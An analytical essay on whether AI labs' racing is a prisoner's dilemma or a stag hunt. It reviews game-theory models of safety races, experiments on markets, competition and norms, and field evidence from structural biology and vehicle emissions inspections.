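In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus in the American industry that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. By September, executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). These statements fit either game, since in both a lab would like everyone to be careful and fears being the only careful one. The games differ because a lab in a prisoner's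 dilemma would go ahead even if it were certain that its rivals would hold back.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt from one model. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated path to AGI, and if either accelerates, both lose something from the added risk. Suppose that coming first is worth 10 and coming second 2, and that a country on the normal path has a 25% chance of beating an accelerating rival. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%, which is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if each country loses 1 from the added risk, and a stag hunt if each loses 3. In the stag hunt, each country should choose the normal path if it thinks the other will do so with probability at least 2/3.

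*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher on the online forum LessWrong, applies similar reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Whoever builds it first gains *W* at the loser's expense, unless it escapes control, which has probability *q* and costs everyone *D*. If nobody builds it, nobody gains or loses. A side that is sure its rival will wait should wait too if

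*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*)

An agreement to wait could be stable if the risk of catastrophe is above a threshold, which is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. According to the essay, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. By their estimates, such an agreement could be stable if a catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as victory is good.

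But mutual waiting can be stable and still hard to reach. In the essay's model, a side that is unsure of its rival should wait only if the probability that the rival waits is at least (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*). If *D* is nine times *W*, that side would have to be almost certain its rival will wait when the risk is barely above 10%, and at least 44% confident when the risk is 20%. The essay accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part.

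The usual reply is that first place is worth too much. The essay quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that being months behind could mean being permanently behind, so any arms-control agreement would be unstable. It also quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued in 2026 that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building AGI and using it are the same act. A country that waits has nothing to retaliate with, so Ash thinks deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50%. In the essay's formula, the threshold is 50% or more only if the harm from a catastrophe is no greater than the benefit of victory, which few people would accept if the catastrophe is human extinction.

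An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Washington and Beijing as knowing that the technology is unsafe but fearing even more that the other will get it first. This fear explains why a country would race against a rival that is racing, but players in a stag hunt would do the same. For the situation to be a prisoner's dilemma, each country must also prefer to race even when it is certain that the other has stopped. Aschenbrenner's argument about a decisive advantage addresses this case.

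Others doubt that racing is in the racers' interest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer. That companies are racing doesn't prove it benefits them, because they may have misjudged their interests. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues more cautiously that self-interest favours a moratorium under certain conditions, and leaves open whether those conditions hold today.

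Most of this dispute concerns states and superintelligence. When an ordinary release fails, much of the harm falls on outsiders, so the lab's own loss may be small compared with the business it could win. If that loss is twice the value of the business, the essay's threshold is 33%, far above the risk a lab would normally see in a new chatbot. A single ordinary release is therefore more likely than building superintelligence to be a prisoner's dilemma. But ordinary releases happen often, which gives reciprocity a chance to work.

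### A near prize and a distant one

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who race in pairs over many rounds, and the time left in the race matters a great deal. Each developer follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safely and then copying the rival's previous move. Developers sometimes switch to the strategy of someone who earns more, so profitable strategies tend to spread.

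In the main example, two developers split a market worth 4 each round in proportion to their speed. Safety precautions cost 1 a round, and skipping them makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. An unsafe developer has some chance each round of being found out, and if it is, it sells nothing that round. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, which the two share if they finish together. A developer that is unsafe throughout loses everything with probability *r*.

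When the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round, and the income along the way hardly matters. If two safe developers share the prize and get 1 each, two unsafe ones get 1.5(1 − *r*) each, because they finish sooner but lose everything with probability *r*. An unsafe developer racing a safe one gets 3(1 − *r*), and the safe one gets nothing. Developers as a group do better with safety if *r* is above 0.33.

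Safety spreads, however, only if safe developers also earn more than unsafe ones when the population is evenly split, which requires *r* to be above 0.78. When *r* is between the two figures, developers end up unsafe although all of them would earn more if all were safe. Adding competitors widens this range, and with five developers in each race the upper limit rises to 0.94.

The range includes both games above. When *r* is below 0.67, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and a developer does better by being unsafe even if its rival is safe. Between 0.67 and 0.78, it is a stag hunt, and a developer would choose safety if it were confident enough that its rival would too. At *r* = 0.7, it would need to be about 82% confident. A strong norm of caution might provide that confidence, but developers who learn only by copying high earners don't acquire it.

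Conditional safety does not change the thresholds when the prize is near, because by the time a conditionally safe developer retaliates, its unsafe rival is already ahead and keeps its lead to the end. Detection makes little difference either, since the unsafe developer loses one round of sales but keeps its place in the race.

In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round, so the income developers earn along the way determines which strategies spread. If nobody ever detects unsafe development, unconditional safety prevails over it only when *r* is above 0.64. Conditional safety prevails when *r* is above 0.25, because an unsafe developer can exploit a conditionally safe rival for only one round. The 0.25 threshold is somewhat generous, since Han and colleagues don't count the risk the conditional developer runs while retaliating. If it ran the same risk as its rival,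 the threshold would be 0.5, which is still below the 0.64 for unconditional safety. Frequent detection favours unconditional over conditional safety, because others detect the retaliator too. With a 50% chance of detection in each round, unconditional safety prevails over unsafe development at any level of *r*.

Abraham and colleagues reach a similar result in a different way. In the repeated version of their model, AGI may arrive in any round and end the game, and until then the countries gain something from ordinary progress. The earlier example with a shared cost of 1 is a prisoner's dilemma if the countries play once. Suppose they play repeatedly, and each round without AGI gives each country 1 if both hold back and 0.5 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets 1.5 and its rival gets nothing. A grim trigger then sustains restraint only if the chance of AGI arriving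 in any given round is below 50%.

Whether labs can rely on reciprocity depends partly on how close they think a decisive prize is. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may never have a finish line, in which case companies would compete indefinitely to stay ahead. Reciprocity would have a good chance of working in such a race. But a lab that expects AGI next year and thinks the winner will take everything has little reason to fear retaliation the year after. Forecasts of an imminent finish could weaken cooperation even if they are wrong.

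### Pledges, networks and publicity as sanctions

A follow-up paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), models developers that can punish each other by slowing each other down. In one case the punisher's speed falls from 1 to 0.7 and the unsafe developer's from 1.5 to 0.5, so the punisher is now faster. If all unsafe developers face a sanction like this, which slows them much more than it slows the punisher, safety spreads even where the risk is so low that developers would earn more by skipping precautions. In those low-risk cases, sanctioning every unsafe developer lowers welfare.

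Welfare here means the developers' average payoff. The models leave out harm to the public, so a sanction that looks excessive in them could be justified if the public would bear much of the damage.

Han and colleagues propose a voluntary commitment instead. Before a race, each developer can offer to take safety precautions, and the commitment binds only if both agree. A developer that breaks the commitment faces the sanction, but one that openly refuses to commit does not. Refusing still has a disadvantage, because developers willing to commit skip precautions when racing a rival that won't. When the risk is low, open refusal becomes the most common strategy. At moderate risk, most developers commit, keep their word and punish those who break theirs. At high risk, they take precautions without any commitment.

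This works less well if punishing a violator slows the punisher a lot. When it slows both equally, some developers commit and then cheat. Others keep their own promises but leave the punishing to someone else, which avoids the slowdown but weakens the sanction. Han and colleagues also tested a version in which an outside institution does the punishing and found similar results, though a smaller penalty produced less safety at moderate risk.

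Developers may also influence their neighbours more than they influence the industry at large. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed always-safe and always-unsafe developers on networks in which each competes with its neighbours and copies successful ones. A regular grid gave almost the same outcome as having every developer compete with every other. Networks in which a few developers had far more connections than the rest made unsafe development much less common when the prize could be won soon, especially if a developer's neighbours were also connected to one another.

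In these uneven networks, well-connected developers tended to act safely when the prize was near, and making them always act safely led others to do the same. When the prize was distant, making only the best-connected of 1,000 developers always act safely was usually enough to make the whole population safe, even where the developers would have earned more by taking risks.

In this model, others copy a well-connected developer because it takes part in more races and collects more payoffs, not because they respect it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of connections, nearly all of the benefit disappeared. This suggests that a prominent lab can spread caution if it visibly prospers while being careful. The model provides less evidence about whether admiration alone would have that effect. Its population of hundreds also resembles the wider industry more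 than the handful of labs at the frontier.

Newspapers can impose a sanction without belonging to the community of developers at all. In the model of da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, users decide whether to adopt products whose safety they can't see. They can pay for careful reporting, which is right with probability *a*, or use free reporting that is no better than a coin toss. If every user follows the careful reports, a safe developer sells with probability *a* and an unsafe one with probability 1 − *a*. Safety pays if

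(2*a* − 1) × (income from a sale) > (extra cost of safety)

If income is 0.4 and safety costs 0.1, reports that are right 90% of the time are enough (0.32 is more than 0.1), but 60% accuracy is too low (0.08 is less than 0.1).

The sanction also tends to weaken when it succeeds. Once most products are safe, users stop paying for reports and adopt everything, so unsafe developers return and the reports become worth buying again. When da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million combinations of starting strategies, the market collapsed in 38.6% of them, with developers unsafe and users adopting nothing. The population could escape this state in simulations where players sometimes experimented with a new strategy.

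Bad press works in this model entirely through lost sales, so it is a form of market pressure. It also works only when the people harmed are customers, because users have no reason to avoid a useful product that harms somebody else, however accurate the reporting.

### Where the two accounts overlap

Askell and colleagues name five conditions that favour cooperation. Each corresponds to one term in the inequality from the first section, where *a* to *d* are a lab's payoffs and *p* is its confidence that the rival will test:

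- High trust means a higher *p*.
- Shared upside means that mutual caution is worth more, so *a* is higher.
- Low exposure means that being careful alone costs less, so *b* is higher.
- Low advantage means that cutting alone gains less, so *c* is lower.
- Shared downside means that mutual haste is worth less, so *d* is lower.

The first condition, trust, has more exceptions than the one Askell and colleagues make for games in which each side wants to do the opposite of the other. Unless the payoffs change, trust also doesn't help in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma above, because a trusted rival is more profitable to exploit.

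Askell and colleagues discuss how markets and law can change the four payoffs. Customers who pay more for safe products raise *a* and *b*, while fines and lawsuits lower *c* and *d*. Peers can also change these payoffs, for example when researchers choose where to work. Such a norm gives a profit-seeking lab a commercial reason to obey it. The market and norms accounts then describe the same event from the perspectives of the lab and the people who influence it, respectively.

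Labs' expectations of each other also matter in both the market and the community norms accounts, which changes the practical conclusion that seemed to follow from the market account. Even if commercial motives explain all the haste, a credible shift in these expectations could increase testing without new laws or changes in customers' behaviour if the labs are in a stag hunt, though not if they are in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

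Reciprocity and sanctions also differ in who has a reason to punish. Criticising a rival or refusing to work with it disadvantages the lab that does it, so a purely self-interested lab would rather leave this to others. The models of reciprocity avoid this problem when retaliation is profitable, as cutting safety testing is once a rival has cut its own. A lab that would lose money by imposing a sanction needs another motive, such as the anger at norm-breakers that Fehr and Schurtenberger describe.

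The accounts also predict different behavior when nobody can reward caution. A lab that tests only because it fears retaliation would cut its testing when it is about to leave the market, or in work that outsiders will never see. A lab whose staff believe that a decent developer tests thoroughly would keep testing even then.

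## Laboratory experiments on racing, competition and norms

Experimenters can vary the competition participants face while keeping their community the same, or vary the community while keeping the competition the same. They also set the payoffs, so they know what a purely self-interested participant would do. But the experiments are less realistic, because most participants are students or online volunteers who play against strangers for small sums, and few know anything about developing AI.

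### A race between two imaginary companies

Fernández Domingos and Han ran their AI race experiment online between June 2024 and July 2025. In each round, paired players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, earnings, risk and position. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average length was about nine rounds.

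In each round, players earned 1 unit each if both chose safe development and 2 each if both chose unsafe development. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The player who had gone further by the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The risk of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

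Two players who are always safe finish level without any risk. Over nine rounds, each gets half the prize and 1 unit a round, or 50 + 9 = 59. Two players who are always unsafe also finish level, and because the risk applies to ties too, each expects

(1 − *r*) × (50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − *r*)

where *r* is the maximum risk. Mutual caution pays better once *r* is above 1 − 59/68, or about 13%.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
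|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

In the 10% group, both players do slightly better if both are reckless. In the other two groups, players who had to choose one policy for the whole race would be in a stag hunt. With a maximum risk of 60%, a player should choose safety if the rival is at least 68% likely to do the same. With a maximum risk of 90%, 3% is enough.

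However, players could change their minds every round, which makes caution harder to sustain. Against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe move wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, that move carries only a 6.7% risk of a setback and raises the player's expected payoff from 59 units to about 103.

Because losers face no risk, coming second can also be more profitable than winning. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and one player is unsafe throughout, while the other is safe in the first round and unsafe afterwards. The player who started safely finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 units, while the winner's expected payoff is 11.8.

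### What the participants did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected participants to make more safe choices when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict choices in the race. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose unsafe development 56% of the time, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they raced.

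The researchers added the 10% group later, after participants had not behaved as the model predicted. Its members chose unsafe development 64% of the time. This was significantly more often than in the other groups in a simple comparison, but the difference was not significant in regressions that account for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk. The groups also took part on different dates and differed in composition, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group.

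The main findings come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Among players whose own last move was safe, the odds of making an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one (a coefficient of 0.61). A player who would otherwise choose unsafe development half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time.

The link is weaker in the type of model that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline level of unsafe play. The coefficient falls to 0.28, equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 1.3, and narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs. If both members of a pair are reckless from the start, each one's choices will predict the other's even if neither is responding to the other. In this model, the best predictor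 of a player's move is that player's own last move, and players who had just been unsafe were less likely to be unsafe again.

The paper's title, which attributes unsafe development to falling behind, goes further than the evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han estimated two full versions of their main regression, with and without the player's first move. Being ahead significantly reduced unsafe choices only in the version that included the first move, and only barely (*p* = 0.048). That result applies only when both players' last moves were safe. When the player's own last move was unsafe, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play.

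Under the rules, players too far behind to catch up would also choose unsafe development out of self-interest, even without any fear of losing the race. They could not suffer a setback, and each unsafe move still earned more than a safe one.

### Fear of losing, or reciprocity

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure and promoting cooperation, but they acknowledge that their experiment never varied the competition. To test the effect of less competition, they would have needed a group that developed the technology without a rival or competed for a smaller prize. Without one, nobody can tell how many of the unsafe choices came from the race and how many from the extra earnings in each round.

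Players' copying of their rival's last move is just as hard to interpret. An unsafe move earned 1.4 units more than a safe one in the same round, whatever the rival did, and the regression controls for the players' positions. So for a player who cares only about money, the rival's last move is useful only for predicting the next one. A player who expects more unsafe moves from the rival may choose them too, to stay in contention for the prize, but resentment or a changed sense of what is acceptable would lead to the same choice.

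The race itself may not have produced the copying. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that people often copy each other's last move in ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where nobody is racing. They asked participants afterwards why they had made their choices and whether the opponent had affected them. Those answers might help separate the motives for copying, but the researchers are leaving them out of the public dataset.

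The experiment also gave norms little chance to influence behaviour. The players were anonymous, met for one race and had no audience. Their recklessness endangered only their own earnings, whereas a norm of careful testing exists largely to protect other people. The experiment therefore provides none of the four comparisons. A later stage of the research might provide some, since Teesside University's project description, *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, lists sanctions, rewards and safety agreements among the measures to test.

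### Trading when somebody else pays

In other experiments, the harm falls on a third party and researchers vary the market. In the best known, *Morals and Markets* (2013) by the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech, some participants decided alone whether to take €10 and let a mouse die. Others bargained as buyers and sellers over how to divide €20, and a mouse died if they reached a deal. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have been killed without the experiment. Of those deciding alone, 46% took the €10, while 72% of sellers in the two-person market agreed to €10 or less.

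In a University of Bonn press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk suggested that people in markets can excuse themselves by thinking that somebody else will trade if they don't. AI developers can make the same excuse for a hasty release. If Falk is right, a market might make developers less careful by making them feel less responsible, as well as by making caution expensive.

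But the original comparison varied both market trading and the number of decisions. People who decided alone did so once, while the traders played ten rounds, and Falk and Szech classified each trader by the lowest price they accepted in any round. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir separated the two effects in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2020). Their participants in Zurich could take a share of 20 Swiss francs or let the experimenters donate 60 francs for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. The table gives the share of participants willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

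| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The market made almost no difference in a single round and no significant difference over ten. Repetition accounts for most of the original gap, and part of the effect of repetition comes from counting each person's least generous round. Using each person's median round instead puts the two figures for ten rounds at about 57% each. Many participants kept to a high standard in some rounds and relaxed it in others. The same problem could affect studies of AI companies, since a lab judged by the worst of its ten releases will look less careful than a similar lab with only one release.

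Bartling and colleagues also measured the norm separately from the behaviour, which Fehr and Schurtenberger regard as essential. They asked 62 other people how most participants would judge someone who took 20 francs instead of allowing the donation, and paid those who guessed the most common answer. All but one expected disapproval. Yet in the one-round experiments, where nobody the participants knew would find out what they chose, about 40% were willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

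These experiments are limited evidence about races because a trader in the two-person markets bargains with a partner and has no competitor who could take the business. The experiments test whether trading makes people less moral, whereas in the market account competition makes caution too expensive, even if developers' moral values stay the same.

### More sellers, and a different country

Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, studied sellers who compete for customers and can choose to avoid harming bystanders. Bartling and Weber (2013) describe the Swiss part of the experiment in detail. Each market had six firms, five consumers and five bystanders. A firm could offer a product that cost nothing to make but took 60 units from a bystander, or a harmless one that cost 10 units to make. Either was worth 50 units to the consumer. In every round, at least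 one firm sold nothing, so firms were under pressure to undercut each other. If everyone had cared only about their own earnings, firms would have sold only the harmful product.

About 45% of the products sold were harmless, and that share remained stable over 24 rounds. Consumers paid more for the harmless product, but not enough to cover its full extra cost, so firms bore the rest. Participants who faced the same choices as the consumers, but outside a market, avoided the harm only slightly more often.

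When Bartling and Weber then added more firms, prices fell, but the harmless product's share of sales rose slightly. They suggest that lower prices left consumers with more to spend on avoiding harm. This result counts against the idea that stronger competition always lowers standards. It does not show what happens when a firm loses its only rival, because even the original markets had more firms than buyers.

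The harmless product survived partly because consumers could identify it and were willing to pay for it. In some versions of the experiment, they had to look up which product was harmless, either for free or for a small fee, and this reduced responsible buying only a little. Customers of AI companies have no such cheap way to check. Firms in the experiment also knew exactly how much harm they would cause, whereas a lab that skips a test may persuade itself that the test would have found nothing.

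Bartling, Weber and Yao also ran the experiment in China, which roughly holds the market constant while changing the community. Outside the market, Swiss and Chinese participants showed about the same concern for the people affected. In the market, harmful production was significantly more common in China. A general difference in kindness cannot easily explain this, and the economists attribute it to weaker norms of responsible market behaviour among their Chinese participants. They add in the 2013 working paper that consumers in markets showed less concern than people deciding alone in both countries, but the gap was much smaller in Switzerland.

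The difference between countries is some of the best experimental support for the norms account, because the market rules were the same in both. It is weaker evidence than randomly assigning people to communities would provide, since people in Zurich and in China may also differ in how they understand the task or in what they expect strangers to do. Either difference could change their choices even if they agree about what is right. The experiment also suggests that both accounts can be true, with norms determining how people respond to a market.

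### Forty-five tests of the same question

Small changes in design can reverse a result, so Huber, Dreber and colleagues (*Competition and moral behavior*, 2023) invited research teams to design their own experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They randomly chose 50 of the 95 designs submitted, and 45 teams delivered working experiments, each with one version that included competition and one that didn't. Huber and colleagues then randomly assigned 18,123 online participants to the 45 experiments.

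The designs varied widely. One experiment had two versions, and in both, participants earned 10p for each puzzle they reported solving, so they could cheat by overreporting. In the competitive version, they also received 70p if they reported more than another participant. In another experiment, people competed for £10 in a computer task and then decided how much of a separate 50p to give to charity. A third offered only symbolic medals for good performance.

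On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by about 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. The effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero in the half of the designs that other teams had rated highest for quality.

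Results differed between designs far more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.17, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly 30% of such designs. Seven designs produced at least suggestive evidence of a harmful effect, and two produced such evidence of a beneficial effect. A single experiment is therefore weak evidence about competition in general, which is a reason for caution about both the mouse experiment and the AI race experiment.

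In 26 of the designs, behaving badly could help a participant win. If the market account is right, competition should do more damage in these than in the other 19, where winning had nothing to do with the moral choice. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference. This is only weak evidence against the market account, because they had limited statistical power to compare groups of designs.

This study comes closest to removing competition while keeping community norms the same, because random assignment made the competing and non-competing groups alike. It suggests that competition itself has a small average effect on morality. But most of the stakes were tiny, and all the participants were online and competed with strangers. A lab that could lose a large part of its business has a far stronger incentive to cut testing than a participant competing for 70p has to act immorally. The small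 average effect is therefore better evidence about whether competing changes people's values than about how they respond when caution becomes very expensive.

### Following what others do

Experiments on norms keep the incentives fixed and vary what people know about each other. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), the economists Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr placed students in groups of four and gave each of them 20 tokens. A token was worth 1 unit to a student who kept it, while a token put into a common fund paid 0.4 units to every member of the group. Each student would earn 32 units if everyone contributed everything and 20 if nobody contributed. But a student earned 0.6 units more for each token kept, whatever the others did.

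The students filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. About half of the 44 students gave more when the others gave more, and about a third gave nothing whatever the others gave. Keeping the tokens always paid better, so a student who wanted only money would have given nothing.

The original experiment kept the payoffs fixed and changed beliefs about peers, and its result favours the norms account for about half of the participants. The result has replicated well. Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk reviewed 17 later studies in 2018 and classified roughly 60% of participants as conditional cooperators and about 20% as free riders. Many conditional cooperators in the original experiment gave a little less than the others' average, which is the pattern that lets standards slip gradually.

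Many people also follow others in markets that harm a third party. Riehm, Fugger and colleagues (2021), in *Social Norms and Market Behavior*, set up online markets with about 300 buyers and 300 sellers from a broad sample of the German population. Each seller had a coupon. If the seller found a buyer for it, the two shared €18. Otherwise, the experimenters gave the money to UNICEF for 50 doses of measles vaccine. Most participants refused to trade.

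In one version, participants could commit to staying out of the market if at least a percentage of the others, which they chose themselves, also stayed out. A significant share used this option, and most of them set a fairly low percentage. Their willingness to follow others could therefore reduce the harm. If developers are similar, a few visibly careful labs might be enough to influence those that are unsure what is expected. However, the payoffs were not entirely constant, because the number of people trading can affect the price.

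Norms also seem to affect whether people excuse themselves by saying that someone else would do it anyway. Riehm and colleagues cite an experiment by Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir in which participants' use of this excuse depended heavily on the social norm. They also cite one by Bernd Irlenbusch and David Saxler, who found that telling people about others' earlier moral behaviour led them to behave more morally. Both results suggest that a community could discourage people from using this excuse when competition makes it available.

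### Paying to punish, and disapproval that costs nothing

A community can enforce a norm only if some of its members are willing to object. Fehr and Gächter tested this willingness in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), using the same kind of common fund. After seeing what the others had contributed, a participant could pay 1 unit to take 3 from someone else. Groups changed after every round and no two people met twice, so a punisher could not gain if the other person then behaved better. Even so, 84% of participants punished somebody at least once in six rounds. Contributions rose when participants could punish and fell when they couldn't.

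Riehm and colleagues found similar behaviour among outsiders. In another version of their market, they assigned an observer to each trader and gave the observer €3 to keep or to spend on punishment. Every euro the observer spent took €3 from the trader if a trade took place. Most observers were willing to spend money on punishment, although the trade had not harmed them. This helps explain why anyone would punish a rival's haste at their own expense, which models of self-interested labs leave unexplained.

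Punishment doesn't always support cooperation. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran a similar experiment in 16 places around the world. In some places, people frequently punished those who had contributed generously, and the option to punish did little or nothing to increase cooperation. Like the comparison of Switzerland and China, the study used the same rules in different communities. A community of developers that mocked cautious labs for being slow could discourage testing in the same way.

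Fines are a poor test of whether disapproval itself matters, because someone who cares only about money would also try to avoid them. In one version of the experiment in *Monetary and Nonmonetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism* (2003), David Masclet and colleagues let participants assign each other points that expressed disapproval but had no effect on earnings. Contributions initially rose about as much as they did with fines, but fines sustained higher contributions over time. This is the closest laboratory equivalent to peer disapproval that doesn't reduce a developer's sales. It suggests that criticism can make people more careful even when it costs them no money, but that the effect may fade if no penalty follows.

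## Field studies from other industries

Participants in most laboratory experiments can lose only a few pounds, whereas people at work can lose customers, jobs or a reputation. Some industries also have evidence that isn't yet available for AI, because only a handful of labs build the most capable models and there is no agreed measure of how well the labs test them. In other fields, researchers have compared thousands of businesses and scientific projects, using records of how carefully people did each job. They have also followed workers from one employer to another, and compared companies inside and outside a voluntary safety programme.

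### Scientists racing to publish

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The biologists deposit their results in a public databank, which scores each structure on measures such as how well it fits the experimental data. A scientist who spends longer on a structure can improve its score, but another team may publish first. Important proteins attract more rivals, so Hill and Stein expected scientists to rush those the most.

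The researchers measured a protein's importance by predicting how often other scientists would cite its structure, using only facts known beforehand, such as the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of importance with proteins at the 10th. The important proteins were about 60% more likely to involve a race between teams. Scientists finished their structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen structure from the important group would be worse than one from the unimportant group about 69% of the time.

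Important proteins may be harder to work on, which could explain some of the drop in quality. Adjusting for protein size, which predicts difficulty, reduced the estimate by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded consortia, whose mission is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have less reason to race. The quality of their work also fell with importance, but by about 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.65 for other scientists. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4, to competition, and consider this estimate conservative because the consortia may race a little too.

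However, people in the consortia also have different colleagues and a different idea of what their work is for, so a stronger norm of careful work could explain part of the gap. Two other results come closer to holding the community constant. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, quality was still about half a standard deviation lower for important proteins, so the gap is not only due to careless scientists choosing important work.

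In a survey experiment, 309 structural biologists imagined having preliminary results for a project. Some read that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and others read that this was unlikely. Those with a likely rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. The scenarios varied competition while keeping the profession the same, and the result is what the market account predicts. But an index of planned quality checks was only 3.4% lower among those with a likely rival. Either scientists would save time mainly in other ways, or they don't like to admit that they would skip checks.

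The scientists race mostly for credit from other scientists, and the contest exists because their profession credits whoever publishes first. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that losing does little harm, since teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish. The study therefore supports the claim that rivalry causes haste, but not that the rivalry has to be commercial.

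The finding should carry over fairly well to AI labs, which also work in secret and gain attention by being first. Labs may even have more freedom to cut corners, because their customers can't look up a quality score. Scientists later redid many of the rushed structures and recovered most of the lost quality, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. A hasty AI release, however, may do harm that can't be undone.

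### Inspection stations with more competitors

Many American drivers have to get their car's emissions tested at a private garage. If the garage fails the car, it may lose a customer who would have spent far more on repairs than on the test. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by illegally passing cars that should fail. Drivers whose car failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

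About 93% of cars passed. After adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage and for the area, each additional station within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate 0.089 percentage points higher. This effect is small, but only about 700 of every 10,000 cars would normally fail, and roughly nine of those pass for each extra competitor. The first competitor made about three times as much difference as this average, and pass rates kept rising until there were five or six. This agrees with the race models on the importance of the first rival, but not with Polborn's prediction that further rivals make everyone more careful.

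Stations choose where to open, so Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't definitively show that competition caused the leniency. Neighbouring stations are also peers, and their inspectors may teach each other how to cheat. To check this, the researchers looked at stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's. These stations have neighbours but no customers to lose, so studying them is roughly like removing the competition while keeping the community. They did not pass more cars when more stations were nearby.

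Fleet stations are a rough comparison, though. The estimates imply that their pass rate fell by about 0.8 points for each extra neighbour, much more than the rise at ordinary stations. Fleet stations in busy areas probably differ from those elsewhere in ways unrelated to competition.

Differences in leniency across drivers and stations are better evidence of market pressure. Owners of luxury cars are less likely to switch stations, and competition had no clear effect on whether their cars passed. New stations, which have few regular customers, responded to nearby competitors about four times as strongly as established ones. If inspectors had just adopted their neighbours' standards, the effect probably wouldn't depend on how easily a driver could leave.

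Competition also mattered only where cheating was easy. Inspectors can hide a fault by erasing a car's stored warnings, which leaves some of its self-checks incomplete. The rules allow two incomplete checks for cars built between 1996 and 2000 but only one for newer cars. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Competitive pressure might likewise have less effect on safety tests that leave a lab little discretion, but many evaluations of AI models depend on judgement.

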